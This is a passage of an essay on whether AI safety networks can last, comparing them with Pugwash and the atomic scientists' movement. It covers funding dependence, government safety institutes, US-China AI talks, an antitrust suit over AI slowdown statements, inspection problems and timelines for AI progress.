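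### Cheap meetings, insecure jobs

A dialogue among professors costs little because universities pay their salaries. Yao, Hinton and Bengio all have university posts, so none of them needs a grant for income. In this respect, the dialogues could survive a bad year much as Pugwash did.

Most people in AI safety are not so lucky. About half the jobs outside the companies probably depend on one funder, and few of them are permanent. The meetings could therefore continue after many of the researchers whose work is discussed there have lost their jobs. Pugwash never faced quite this problem, because universities and weapons laboratories would have kept employing physicists whatever happened to arms control.

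The assembly has several sponsors, but the AI safety field as a whole has one dominant funder. Gifts from Anthropic's shareholders would add funders, but these would not be independent.

### National branches and rival governments

The closest equivalents in AI safety to Pugwash's national groups are the government institutes that test AI models, though they only loosely resemble them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had set up such institutes or similar bodies by early 2025. These have paid staff and official access, but they must adapt to a change of government, whereas an American Pugwash group that irritated the State Department could carry on with a smaller budget.

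Independent groups are growing. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026) reports that the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries to its second annual conference, in Paris. AI Safety Connect meets twice a year, alongside AI summits and the UN General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). But a large international conference does less to help a network last than a few dozen committees that raise their own money and choose whom to send.

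Demand from rival governments is much stronger than it was a year ago. The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former American officials thought Washington would learn about China's advances and weaknesses from the talks. This motive is selfish, but Pakistanis also came to Pugwash for selfish reasons.

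In September the United States and China discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government agreed to slow down, as Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, and Donald Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Each government sees the other as the main obstacle to safety, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

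Official talks could make the scientists' dialogues seem unnecessary, as may have happened to the Doty group. But the talks could also give the scientists more officials to brief, and Pugwash kept growing after the superpowers began negotiating.

The most encouraging case is an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security, which is older and less famous than the others. R. David Edelman, an American who has taken part for seven years, discussed it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). It must therefore have been running by about 2019, three years before ChatGPT. At least one dialogue on AI could thus attract Americans and Chinese when most people were not thinking about the subject, though it mainly concerns security rather than AI safety in general.

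### A purpose that can change

If the problem AI safety researchers fear most turns out to be far away, they can study others, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or AI in military command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) already argues that AI researchers should pay less attention to superintelligence and more to the systems that armies are buying now.

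AI safety networks could move into ordinary military or consumer safety, an alternative the physicists of 1946 did not have ready when international control failed. But many people joined AI safety, and many donors fund it, specifically because they fear losing control of very advanced AI, and some of them would regard such a move as a defeat. A network can survive the move but lose the people who cared most about its original purpose, as some of Pugwash's old guard felt had happened to them.

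### When the experts work for the companies

Much of the best knowledge about advanced AI is inside the companies that sell it. Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind came to Castel Gandolfo. Two weeks later, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders signed an appeal of their own, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they might be close to automating AI research and asked the American government to support international work on tools for controlling its pace.

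The number of insiders who signed suggests that company researchers will speak up, at least while their employers allow it. They are a little like the Soviet scientists at Pugwash, who had to watch what they said but could take an argument to the people in charge. Unlike those scientists, AI researchers can resign and find other work. They can then talk more freely, but they soon know less about what the company is doing.

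Talks between companies raise a legal problem that Pugwash never had. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

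The suit may fail, but it could still make company lawyers nervous, perhaps most of all about off-the-record meetings. Privacy was one of Pugwash's main attractions. Academic dialogues are less exposed because professors in Beijing and Montreal are not business competitors, but they cannot make promises on a company's behalf.

There is some hope for cooperation between rivals. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

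### Does AI need a Pugwash?

Supporters of the idea often begin with the treaties credited to Pugwash. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presents the International Dialogues as a similar exchange and credits Pugwash with influence on at least five arms control agreements. That is more than historians have shown, but a weaker claim would justify the dialogues, since such inexpensive meetings could be worth holding even if they influenced fewer agreements.

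Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, also recommend Pugwash as an example. They want places where AI researchers and arms control experts can talk, and they give three reasons for comparing AI with nuclear weapons. They consider the dangers similar in scale, nuclear arms control offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building trust and checking each other's compliance, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas of deterrence. The third reason makes the comparison convenient but doesn't show that it is accurate.

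The same paper contains much of the case against. Drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, Fujimoto and Benz note that governments built nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are leading on AI. Bombs are physical and take large plants to make, but software is easy to copy and hide. AI also changes so fast that a treaty could be out of date before diplomats finish it.

Of the differences between nuclear weapons and AI, inspection may be the hardest to overcome. After the INF Treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Nobody has a comparable instrument that shows whether an AI model will behave dangerously. Fujimoto and Benz see a closer parallel to AI in biological weapons, where many companies and laboratories do research with both peaceful and military uses. The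 treaty banning those weapons still has no formal inspection system after decades of negotiation.

This is a strong objection to expecting an AI treaty soon, but a weaker one to a Pugwash for AI. Pugwash scientists spent years studying how to detect underground tests and inspect chemical plants because nobody had settled those questions, and AI experts could likewise study how to inspect models and data centres. Even the specialists at Pugwash's Rome workshop, who had doubts about the analogy, wanted Pugwash to continue.

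The speed of change in AI is a harder problem for a network that meets once a year. Pugwash ran workshops on nuclear forces for almost two decades, and missiles changed slowly enough that a participant could miss a year and still follow the discussion. An AI expert who missed a year might find the technical papers obsolete. Trust between participants should last longer than the papers if the same people keep coming.

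The Cold War comparison may also put off some Chinese scientists or officials. Lee reports that in September Chinese state media called American proposals to slow AI a "Cold War playbook", and the foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering". They were criticising the slowdown, not scientific dialogues, but an organisation that advertises itself as the new Pugwash might still be less welcome in China than in the United States.

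### No Hiroshima

AI has not had a disaster that everyone remembers. Hiroshima and Bravo gave the nuclear scientists a common reference point and anniversaries to mark. The Chicago assembly coincided with the 80th anniversary of the first atomic test. Such anniversaries help a little by giving newspapers and donors a reason to pay attention in an otherwise quiet year.

The atomic scientists' movement faded only a few years after Hiroshima, and the Soviet bomb brought it hardly any new members. A memorable disaster probably does more to revive a network than to sustain one. AI safety networks would not have that help in recovering unless a disaster happened first.

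### If AI takes longer than expected

In late 2026 AI is advancing quickly and is constantly in the news, but that might not last. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, in which AI rapidly improves AI until it is better than any human expert, at about 20%.

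Fourteen years is a long time for this field. The Federation of American Scientists lost most of its income in five years. A donor who expects AI to transform the world by 2030 can justify spending very fast, but may feel misled in 2031 if that transformation hasn't happened. Funders and researchers who tie their case to short forecasts risk the kind of disappointment that MacArthur had with its 2025 goal.

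But slow progress would not necessarily mean a loss of attention. On Erdil's forecast, AI could still take over a great deal of work in the 2030s, so people would have good reason to keep arguing about it. A real stall, in which new models stopped getting much better, would hurt the field more. AI companies would probably cut safety teams along with other teams, and the US and China would have less reason to discuss superintelligence.

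Attention could also fall while the danger was still growing, as it did after the 1963 test ban. An agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents could have the same effect, even if it did nothing to slow development.

AI safety went through a long quiet period when the field was small, but it has not yet gone through one at its present size. In the years before ChatGPT, a small core of people at places like the Future of Humanity Institute preserved the field's ideas and trained others, which is close to what sociologists call abeyance.

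If the largest funder left and nobody replaced it, about 500 to 600 of the field's roughly 1,100 people would probably keep their jobs, still more than the field had in 2022. That would be enough people to keep the main ideas and contacts going, as long as they included some of the experienced people and could agree on what to do.

But a field that has shrunk from 1,100 people to 500 is in a different position from one that has just grown to 500. Hundreds of former colleagues would be looking for work, thousands of people would have training they could not use, and fewer students would apply. The International Dialogues might continue with little trouble, since professors could still meet. It would be harder to find younger scientists to succeed them after several years of almost no hiring.
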